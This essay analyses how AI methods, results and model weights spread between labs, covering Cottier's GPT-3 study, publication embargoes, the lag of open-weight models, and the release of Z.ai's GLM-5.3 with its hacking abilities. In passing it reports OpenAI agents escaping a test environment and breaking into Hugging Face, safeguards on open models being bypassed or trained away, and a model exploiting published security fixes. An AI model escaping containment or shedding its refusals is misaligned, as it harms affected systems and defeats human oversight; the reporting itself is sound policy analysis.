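Probably the most detailed study of how a language-model method spread dates from 2022. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, examined how other labs got models like GPT-3. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, built a database of nine models including GPT-3, and interviewed or emailed around 30 people, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. Seven of the nine models counted as "GPT-3-like", which roughly meant that they predicted text, had taken at least 10²³ operations to train and were about as capable as GPT-3 or better.

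DeepMind, then a separate lab under Google's parent company, had a better model called Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Outsiders couldn't get the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 until Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3 was published.

DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish a paper about it until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3's publication. OPT-175B was only partly open, since researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on the 14 tests given to both, which was the largest gap Cottier allowed for calling two models "equally good", and he later added that OPT-175B was very likely much weaker overall. An open model truly equal to GPT-3 therefore probably took longer than 23 months to appear.

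The obstacles other labs had faced depended on how rich they were. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. By Cottier's account, they had not realised how useful such a large model would be or how predictable the gains from scale were, and they built their own after seeing GPT-3's results. Other labs mainly lacked computing power and, to a lesser extent, people with the right experience. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run. Two years later, Meta spent only about $1.7 million on the final run for OPT-175B, mostly because it had better chips.

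Cottier also tried to work out how much time or money each kind of published information saved, or would have saved:

| Information | Who would benefit | Estimated saving | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-3 and scaling-law papers | the first other lab to get there | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters | anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of the computing cost | 1% to 20% |
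| GPT-3's training code | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large dataset and the code to process it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

EleutherAI is a collective of independent researchers, most of whom worked far less than full time on its model, GPT-NeoX-20B. OpenAI published the papers and the hyperparameters, so the rows for those estimate what publication saved. The rows for the code estimate what publication would have saved, since OpenAI didn't release it.

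Every figure in the table is Cottier's guess. The 7 and 23 months rest on the dates of actual models, but nobody can observe how long Meta would have taken with OpenAI's code. He warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten and that many conclusions rest on argument and intuition. He puts the time EleutherAI saved by copying GPT-3's hyperparameters at two weeks in one part of the study and one month in another. The ordering seems more trustworthy than the numbers. Details saved a volunteer group more time than they saved Meta, and they hardly mattered to Google.

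Cottier puts Meta's total computing cost for OPT-175B, including failed attempts, at $6 million. The hyperparameter figure, eight percent of that, comes to about half a million dollars, which would be a large expense for EleutherAI but not for Google.

Cottier found that publishing weights late gave little help to the top developers. When OPT-175B came out, Google and DeepMind already had better models, and they needed chips and engineers to build the next ones. He guessed that the open models of 2022 would speed up progress on practical tasks by about half a month, because more people could experiment with them, but would not noticeably speed up the training of larger models.

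Cottier thinks OpenAI and DeepMind probably slowed diffusion significantly by delaying the GPT-3 and Gopher papers. He estimates that OpenAI could have published four months sooner and DeepMind nine months sooner. Both labs seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He didn't calculate how much the delays slowed diffusion, but his other figures suggest an effect of four months for GPT-3. If no other lab would have matched the model on its own until at least a month after OpenAI published, then the full delay counts. On his central guess, OpenAI could have waited another six months before a rival matched it.

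GPT-3 may have been unusually hard to copy. One reader objected that smaller companies had matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 much faster, with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion took about a sixth as many operations to train as GPT-3, on chips up to six times as efficient, which made it roughly 36 times cheaper. If cost explains the difference, a published idea that costs millions of dollars to try spreads more slowly than a cheap one.

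### What the labs publish now

In all of Cottier's cases, the developers published the architecture, the hyperparameters and other details of training. He gave a 70% chance that the top three labs would publish less in future, and they did. Samuel Bowman wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (April 2023) that developers no longer generally disclosed the techniques behind the newest models. Around the same time, Anthropic said that it rarely publishes work on capabilities, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress.

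Google DeepMind published openly for longer, but it tightened its rules too. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (excerpted on Slashdot). Google's researchers had published the Transformer in 2017, but one current employee told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocks some papers altogether, including those that contain sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that make Gemini look bad. According to joshuaberkowitz.us, Google DeepMind responded that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

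The company's answer and the complaint can both be true, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the five that a competitor would most like to read. An embargo has a known end, so it can delay a rival by six months at most. Papers that are blocked outright could matter more, but outsiders can't count them.

The leading American labs mostly publish results for their newest models, such as test scores and safety reports. OpenAI and Anthropic added loss figures for their base models only in late 2026. Chinese labs have published more about their methods. Epoch AI singles out DeepSeek's MLA, a way to save memory, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Western labs can read about these too, and Epoch AI suspects that this is why the big labs still follow the open literature. A lab can gain on those that publish by learning from their work while keeping its own methods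 secret.

A lab that bans papers, though, may have to pay its staff more or lose some of them, along with what they know. Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputation, and that the most capable young researchers care about this most.

### How quickly rivals matched later secrets

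There are a few cases in which a lab kept something back and one can date the first match.

| What the lab kept back | Who matched it | Months after the announcement | How good the match was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019): the largest models' weights | two master's students at Brown University | about 6 | a similar model |
| GPT-3 (2020): code and weights | DeepMind, with Gopher | 7 | better |
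| AlphaFold 2 (2020): most of the method | an academic team, with RoseTTAFold | about 7 | 80.3% against 90.2% |
| o1 (2024): the method and the raw reasoning | Anthropic, internally | about half a month | unconfirmed |
| o1 (2024): the method and the raw reasoning | DeepSeek, with R1 | about 4 | somewhat weaker |
| Mythos Preview (2026): the model and the method | OpenAI, with GPT-5.5 | about half a month | about equal at hacking |

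AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, is the clearest test of what a determined team can do with hints. The academics knew that it used attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, to compare related proteins, and that it predicted a shape directly from those comparisons. They didn't know the exact architecture, the loss functions (the formulas that score the system's errors during training) or DeepMind's training tricks. Their system, RoseTTAFold, reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy with perhaps half the computing power. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, so nobody knows how long the academics would have taken to close the remaining ten-point gap in accuracy on their own.

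Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and considers it plausible. Two weeks would be enough to get some version of the method working, but hardly enough to train and test a product. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

Those counts all start from the announcement. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before, and no rival released anything similar in the interval, although journalists had written about the project. Measured from when OpenAI had the method, its lead was therefore longer than four months, possibly much longer. If the rumour about Anthropic is true, OpenAI lost most of its protection when it showed that the method worked. Google and DeepMind had reacted to GPT-3 in much the same way.

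Mythos Preview is different because nobody copied it. OpenAI developed GPT-5.5 separately and may have used other methods to match its results. Such a match shows that a rival didn't need access to the unpublished method, but it doesn't prove that the rival discovered the same method.

### The secrets missing from the table

A table like this can include a method only after someone has matched it, so it leaves out the methods that are still secret, which have lasted longest. Suppose labs had ten secret methods. Rivals matched five of them after 2, 4, 5, 7 and 7 months, and the other five are still secret after two years. The table would show an average of 5 months, but the average for all ten is at least 14.5 months.

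The table also over-represents famous results. Thousands of people tried to work out how o1 reasons, whereas a private trick that makes training 20% cheaper may attract no imitators, because no outsider knows it exists. In the other direction, the table probably overstates how long some methods stayed secret from other top labs, because a rival that quietly rediscovers a method has no reason to tell anyone. This second error seems unlikely to outweigh the missing cases, but nobody has the data to check.

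Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for lasting secrets indirectly. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and asked how well each one's computing power and release date predicted its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If a company's models regularly beat the prediction, the company presumably has something that others lack. The equation is

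*Y* = β₀ + β log *C* + δ + ν + ε

*Y* is a transformed version of the score, *C* is the computing power used in training, δ is the effect of the release period, ν is the effect of the company, and ε is the remaining effect, specific to the individual model.

DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Improvements shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in the data, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek's advantage over the small developers equaled about eight months of shared progress. Microsoft's would equal more than three years, which is hard to believe of a company that wasn't leading the field. The company effect must also reflect other things, perhaps Microsoft's focus on small models. Even by Mertens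 and colleagues' own definition, it includes good data, strong teacher models and engineering skill, and a rival can't copy all of these by reading a paper.

At the frontier, secrets seemed to matter much less. Computing power accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. Company advantages mattered more for small, efficient models that reached a level the leaders had already passed. If that pattern is real, secrecy slows the spread of methods to poorer developers more than it slows the frontier.

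That conclusion may already be out of date, because the data end in March 2025 and the best model in the last period was GPT-4.5. A month later OpenAI released o3, which scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index despite having a weaker base model. The method behind o1 and o3, which was OpenAI's secret a few months earlier, had improved the most capable models.

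Followers may catch up more slowly if labs share less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes how developers with small budgets approach the frontier as chips and methods improve for everyone, but it also says that private innovations could slow this down substantially. The small developers still catch up eventually, provided that shared progress doesn't stop entirely, but it could take much longer than it used to.

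### Who gains from a published method

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to predict who gains from publication. They had criminals and propagandists in mind, but the reasoning also applies to rival labs. Someone benefits from a published method only if they are capable enough to use it and were not about to get it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call the second consideration "counterfactual possession". They use "Goldilocks zone" to describe the position of people who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it.

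Who gains from a release depends on the kind of information released. A deep insight helps strong researchers who hadn't quite reached it. Code helps weaker researchers, because strong ones can write their own once they have read the paper. Weights help people who can't afford the training run. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps almost everyone with the skill to use it.

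Cottier's guesses two years later fit this quite well. Cottier guessed that the insight behind GPT-3 helped Google and DeepMind, and that the missing code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. A lab can therefore choose whom to delay. Publishing the idea without the code delays small groups but hardly affects the lab's closest competitors. To slow those competitors, the lab has to withhold the idea or the fact that it works.

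Researchers who want to publish something risky often say that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is reasonable advice, but one lab's silence still delays the method only until another group publishes it. However, the prediction that someone else will publish can be self-fulfilling. If five labs each publish because they expect one of the other four to do it, the method comes out at once, even though all five might have preferred to wait.

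Bostrom argues that if all the labs in a race have the same algorithms, they can differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front and the leader can't stop without losing its place. He imagines a developer that needs six months to make a finished system safe. It could take that time and stay ahead if it led by a year, but not if it led by two months. In recent years another lab has typically matched the leader in about three and a half months, so a leader that took six months would lose its place. Secrecy could give the leader the extra time only if it kept rivals from getting something they needed.

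Bostrom expects openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of progress. Free access to ideas saves researchers from repeating each other's work, but it may also discourage companies from paying for research that competitors can use. Copying still takes time and effort, so an inventor has a head start even when the idea is free. When a single lab decides to be more open, the discouragement mostly disappears, and Bostrom thinks progress probably speeds up a little. By the same logic, a single lab that becomes less open probably slows the field a little.

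Bostrom argues that whatever a lab publishes long before the decisive stage of AI development will have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside. A lab might therefore publish freely at first and withhold its methods later, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

Bostrom expected computing power to decide the race if labs shared their methods. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power mostly decided it even though the leading labs had largely stopped sharing. The secrets may have leaked quickly, or perhaps no lab had a secret big enough to matter at the frontier until reasoning models arrived.

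### Keeping quiet about what models can do

A lab may also withhold test results, evaluation tasks and small improvements to agents, hoping that fewer people will get excited and invest. Christiano argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that this gains less time than it seems to. His argument is about information on capabilities, mainly those of agents built from language models, not about training methods in general.

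His main argument concerns easy gains. If few people work on agents today, simple improvements lie waiting, and when investment arrives later, people will find them quickly. Information that speeds agents up now therefore leaves less to speed up afterwards. His guess is that accelerating progress by one day today gives back half a day later, and he has sympathy for values anywhere from 0 to 0.9. If later progress gives back a share *c*, then

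*lasting delay* = *delay now* × (1 − *c*)

If a lab's decision not to publish slows the field by ten days, five days of that delay would last under Christiano's central guess, and between one and ten days under his full range.

He adds that governments and other outsiders learn a lot from such publications, while the people who push progress hardest learn least, because they use the models every day and already know what the models can do. Those people also work so hard already that a little more enthusiasm makes little difference. He admits that he is guessing, and that some people believe instead that progress today builds momentum for more progress tomorrow.

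Cottier's account of 2020, in which Google and DeepMind apparently changed course when they learned what GPT-3 could do, can be reconciled with this view by considering what rivals already believed. In 2020 few labs believed that a much larger language model was worth the money, so the news sped them up by about six months. By 2023 every leading lab believed it, and they learned little from another good test score. On that reading, withholding a result slows competitors if the result would surprise them, but has almost no effect if it would confirm what they expect.

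Christiano's figure for agents is probably also out of date. He says that less of a delay is made up later in areas that already attract heavy investment, because there is less room to catch up. Agents were a side interest in 2023 and are now central to the labs' business. Delaying agents by a day now might therefore cause a lasting delay of more than the half-day he estimated, if a lab could still delay them by keeping quiet about test results.

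### Rediscovery doesn't make a method public

If a lab refuses to sell a model, a rival with an equal model can sell its own the next day and earn money from it. But a rival can't publish a method the lab has kept secret until it discovers the method itself or learns it from a leak. Even then, it has the same commercial reason to stay silent as the first lab, because publishing would mostly help its competitors.

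The delay is therefore different for rival labs and for everybody else. Suppose that five labs are working independently, that each would take ten months on average to find a method, and that the chance of finding it is the same every month. The first lab finds it after about two months on average, because five labs together are five times as likely as one to find it in any short period. But if only one of the five would publish it, the public waits ten months on average. If none would, the public waits until somebody leaks it or an outsider works it out.

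If the rumour is right, Anthropic had o1's method within two weeks and didn't publish it. The public had no recipe for a reasoning model until DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, four months after o1-preview. If DeepSeek had been as secretive as the American labs, small developers would have had to wait for someone else to publish one, perhaps a group that releases open models in protest at closed ones.

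A six-month embargo on a Google DeepMind paper would hold up a university group for the full six months, unless another lab published the idea first. OpenAI would wait only until its own researchers had the same idea or it hired someone who knew it. If Google DeepMind never released the paper, OpenAI's wait would stay the same, but the university group could wait indefinitely.

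## If a lab keeps its weights closed, who releases equal ones, and when?

A university group that learns a lab's method still has to pay for a training run. If the lab publishes its weights, the group needs only the machines to run the model. The largest labs gain much less from published weights, as Cottier found with the open models of 2022, so keeping weights closed mostly delays diffusion until another developer publishes equally good ones.

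### What weights give that a service doesn't

Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines, so no data goes back to the developer. They can train it further for a particular job, and they pay only for computing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the developer can't change or withdraw a model that somebody has downloaded. A firm running downloaded weights can't lose its model the way Fable 5's customers did in June 2026.

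In July 2026, Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights, had to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, which had escaped from a test environment. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the leading American models' safeguards kept them from helping, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai.

Attackers have the same freedom. A developer can monitor conversations, block answers and ban users only while it controls access to the model. Once the weights are public, the main protection left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI warns that further training can often undo this. Refusals hardly hindered AISI's own tests of open models. A developer also cannot recall a model if it later discovers a danger, because people can keep copies on private machines and share them.

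Not everyone who can download a model can run it, though. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes. That is a little over two bits per parameter, so a copy that size is heavily compressed and probably performs somewhat worse. A company can rent a suitable server, but a hobbyist with a gaming PC has to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

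### How far behind the best open weights are

Researchers have measured the gap between open and closed models in several ways. Epoch AI compares them on its general index, the ECI. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updates an October 2025 estimate to cover the first five months of 2026. AISI compares models on hacking tasks and simulated company networks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the most recent hacking figure, which comes from Epoch AI's cyber index.

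| Measurement | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, July 2026: overall ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, July 2026: hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
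| Lyptus Research's hacking tasks, early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month gap on the general index is probably too short. Epoch AI also puts the gap at eight points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. It compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Scores for individual models also suggest a gap longer than four months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that closed models had passed five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, the best open model until Kimi K2.6 came out, was eight months behind by the same measure. The scores are uncertain by several points, so counting a slightly lower score as a match can change the estimated gap by months.

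Open models also look better on tests whose questions are public. The gap can be measured as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. It is four to six months across nine public tests and eight to ten months across eight private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to that kind of question. But part of the difference could come from how the private tests are run. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score.

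The hacking figures differ partly because they come from different months. Closed models made an unusually large jump in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched two models from before that jump, Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on separate tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (the previous November) on the simulated networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks, and it declined to predict whether open models would repeat the April jump as quickly.

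By October they had nearly done so. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, though Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The lag of six to seven months is measured from October, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, when they were about four to six months behind. The lag then grew because no better open model came out, while the best closed models reached 171.

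All these comparisons use release dates, and the best closed models are often unreleased. The true gap may therefore exceed four months, as Tech Jack Solutions notes in a summary of Epoch AI's May analysis. GLM-5.3 would be another six weeks behind Mythos Preview if the count started when Anthropic's staff had the model instead of at its launch.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China) launched GLM-5.3 through its own service on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for about two weeks. The model had become better at hacking than Z.ai expected. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only two months earlier. The new model's card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training on an unchanged base model, so a lab that had given up training larger base models could have made the same improvements.

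*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the model improved. Z.ai gave it many more practice tasks, and more varied ones, some of them built by AI agents. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, which defenders also need to do. The model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks grew even faster, although Z.ai hadn't aimed for that.

The result was uneven in Z.ai's own tests. CyberGym measures whether a model can find flaws and confirm they are real, and the other two tests measure whether it can exploit them.

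| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but solved only about half as many exploitation tasks as they did on ExploitGym. The lead of less than one point on CyberGym means little, particularly because Z.ai ran that test only once.

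OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, objected on 17 August, before the weights were released. He warned that open models that hack nearly as well as the best models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but AISI, which doesn't sell models, has similar worries about misuse of open weights.

When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it failed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models without safeguards succeeded on an average of 20. But GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than Kimi K3, so the earlier result gives little reassurance about GLM-5.3.

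People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence lets people alter the model and use it commercially. Only companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review to sell access to it. By early September, Hugging Face had counted about 410,000 downloads, many of them probably automated or repeated, and was listing 37 compressed versions and three that other developers had trained further.

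Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, then confirmed that the model was capable by running the published weights through 13 simulated attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Irregular had first noticed this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, more than eight months earlier. In a separate test of finding flaws, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. This makes the model look better at discovering new flaws than it is, though closed models also use memorized code.

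*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards in most simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the comparison is consistent with AISI's general point about open weights.

### What two weeks could achieve

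People who needed GLM-5.3's weights had to wait the full 14 days that Z.ai delayed them, because no other developer had published an equally good hacking model.

Z.ai used the time for extra safety tests with selected partners. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on launch day that it had also built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service. A user who runs the weights elsewhere can leave out both and train the model to stop refusing, so another month of work on those safeguards would have done little to hinder attackers. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

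Defenders could make better use of the time. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects. But serious flaws reported through Project Glasswing had taken two weeks on average to patch, so 14 days might be enough to repair a flaw already found but not to find and repair most of the others.

A test on Firefox shows why a short delay can't protect users for long. Mozilla publishes some repairs to the browser's code before it ships them, so an attacker can study a repair to learn what was broken. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 tried this on six recent releases and succeeded on all six, for about $1,000 each. A two-week delay protects users only from attacks during those two weeks, and the next published repair gives attackers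 the same opportunity. Shipping repairs faster would help for as long as Mozilla kept it up.

Attackers shut out by Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in April could download a model with roughly comparable hacking ability on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most of that delay came from Z.ai being behind, and 14 days came from its restraint.

### GPT-2's nine months

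OpenAI had tried a much longer delay in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so when it announced the model on 14 February, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November. OpenAI could look for misuse before each larger release, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of any.

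Two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on 22 August 2019, using about $50,000 worth of computing. This was 189 days after OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI released the original 75 days later, and that extra delay affected only people who needed the original or thought the copy was worse.

Two students could end OpenAI's restraint on GPT-2 because the model was cheap to train and OpenAI had explained how it worked. Almost nobody could do the same for a leading model now. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 44 times the minimum Cottier set for counting a model as GPT-3-like. If a lab withholds its weights today, how long it takes for equal ones to be released therefore depends mostly on when another large developer has a comparable model and is willing to give it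 away.

### Who still publishes

Meta was the best-known Western publisher of large open-weight models for several years. It released Llama 2 in 2023, Llama 3.1 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and offered it only as a service.

If Meta would otherwise have published Muse Spark's weights at launch, its change of policy delayed open weights of that quality by nearly four months. The next open model at about that level was Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, with the weights due at the end of the month. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's general index, about five points above GLM-5.1, then the best open model. Closed models had reached GLM-5.1's level eight months before Muse Spark's launch and Muse Spark's level two months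 before it, so publishing the weights would have cut open models' lag behind closed ones from eight months to two.

Alibaba's change was more gradual. It had kept some of its largest Qwen models closed since at least January 2025, while publishing others that were about as good. Its open Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, scored slightly higher than the closed Qwen3-Max from September. By spring 2026 Alibaba was also keeping Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. That model scored 149.1, just below the open GLM-5.1, so people who wanted open weights lost little.

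Baidu's founder, Robin Li, argued for closed models in 2024, but after DeepSeek's success the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. It then kept its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, closed that November.

American labs still publish the weights of some models, but not their best ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which scored nine points higher. Google published a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model in April 2026 while keeping its Gemini models closed. The French company Mistral also publishes some models and sells others only as a service.

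That leaves Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek as the main publishers near the top. A lab that is behind has good reasons to give its model away, since customers have little reason to pay for a closed model that is worse than a competitor's, while a free one attracts developers and attention. As its models improve, those reasons weaken and it has more to lose, both in sales and in blame for misuse. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything, but added the security review for GLM-5.3. (It kept the MIT licence for a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.)

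### If the strongest publishers stop

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of how much each publisher matters. The table shows which open model would have been the best on 19 April 2026, the day before Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, if the best open models of one or more publishers had never existed. It covers only the larger publishers that Epoch AI had scored, and also shows how long before that date closed models had passed the remaining model's level.

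| Publishers removed | Best open model left | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 |
| Z.ai | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai and Moonshot | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 12 |
| Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 145.8 | 12 |
| all four | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | 16 |

Removing one publisher doesn't change the gap here, and removing two or three adds about four months. The gap doubles only if all four are removed. The exact steps depend on when closed models happened to come out, and the differences between neighbouring rows are within the error of the scores. A smoother estimate, at 14 points a year, gives nearly the same result: three and a half extra months without the top three publishers, and about eight without all four.

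A single publisher can matter more for a particular skill. On separate hacking tasks in AISI's July tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026. The best open model from another publisher, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched one from November 2025. Without GLM-5.2, the gap between open and closed models on the day it came out would have been almost seven months instead of a little over four. In Z.ai's August comparison, GLM-5.3 had the best open score on ExploitBench, at 54.4%. Without it, the best would have been around 32%, a figure that CAISI also found for Kimi K3.

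These calculations assume that removing a publisher would leave everyone else's models unchanged. But DeepSeek and Moonshot can learn from Z.ai's papers and weights, and might have progressed more slowly without them. Another company might also replace a missing publisher. Nvidia, for example, publishes models and benefits from good open weights even if it earns nothing from the models, because it sells the chips people need to run them.

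If everyone releasing weights near the frontier stopped, people would keep the weights they already had, because nobody can recall them. The gap between open and closed models would grow by a month every month. Measured in points, it would grow at an increasing rate if the frontier kept accelerating. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed score on Epoch AI's general index rose from 169 in October to 174 in November.

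A joint stop is possible because the three main publishers are all Chinese companies, and the Chinese government could restrict them together. The US government has less control over them. The White House's voluntary review of models for hacking risk reportedly didn't cover open models in August, though Axios reported that the administration was considering ways to regulate them. American rules could stop American companies from hosting or building on a Chinese model, but they couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing its next one or remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

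## When does one lab's restraint lead others to hold back too?

The delay calculations so far assume that rivals keep to their own plans when one lab holds back. Rivals might instead follow its example, which would lengthen the delay, or hurry to supply what is missing, which would shorten it. A rival can follow the lab's example only if it notices the restraint, and has little reason to do so unless it believes the restraint is real. Whether it notices and believes depends on what people outside the lab can see.

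### What outsiders can see

| Restraint | How outsiders learn that a lab is holding back | How they learn that it has resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Not training | the lab or its evaluators tell them | a new model appears, months later |
| Not deploying | the lab announces a model but doesn't sell it | the model goes on sale |
| Not publishing a method | usually they don't | the paper comes out |
| Not releasing weights | the model is on sale but nobody can download it | the weights appear online |

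Withholding weights is the easiest kind of restraint to check, because anyone can look on Hugging Face. If a lab releases weights it promised to withhold, the whole field knows the same day. Holding back a product is nearly as visible, but it only looks like restraint if outsiders know that the lab has a model to sell. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while keeping it off general sale, but it was much quieter about its three internal models from August to November, whose scores it published only in December.

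A halted training run leaves almost no sign, because a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. The problem looks harder if training takes less computing power than people assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a post reported by 机器之心 that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a tenth of the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 could finish a run of that size in a little over four months, while the rest did something else.

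Even past pauses are hard to count. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late July that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause model training. That pause was apparently separate from the ones in August and September, and outsiders know about all three only because OpenAI mentioned them.

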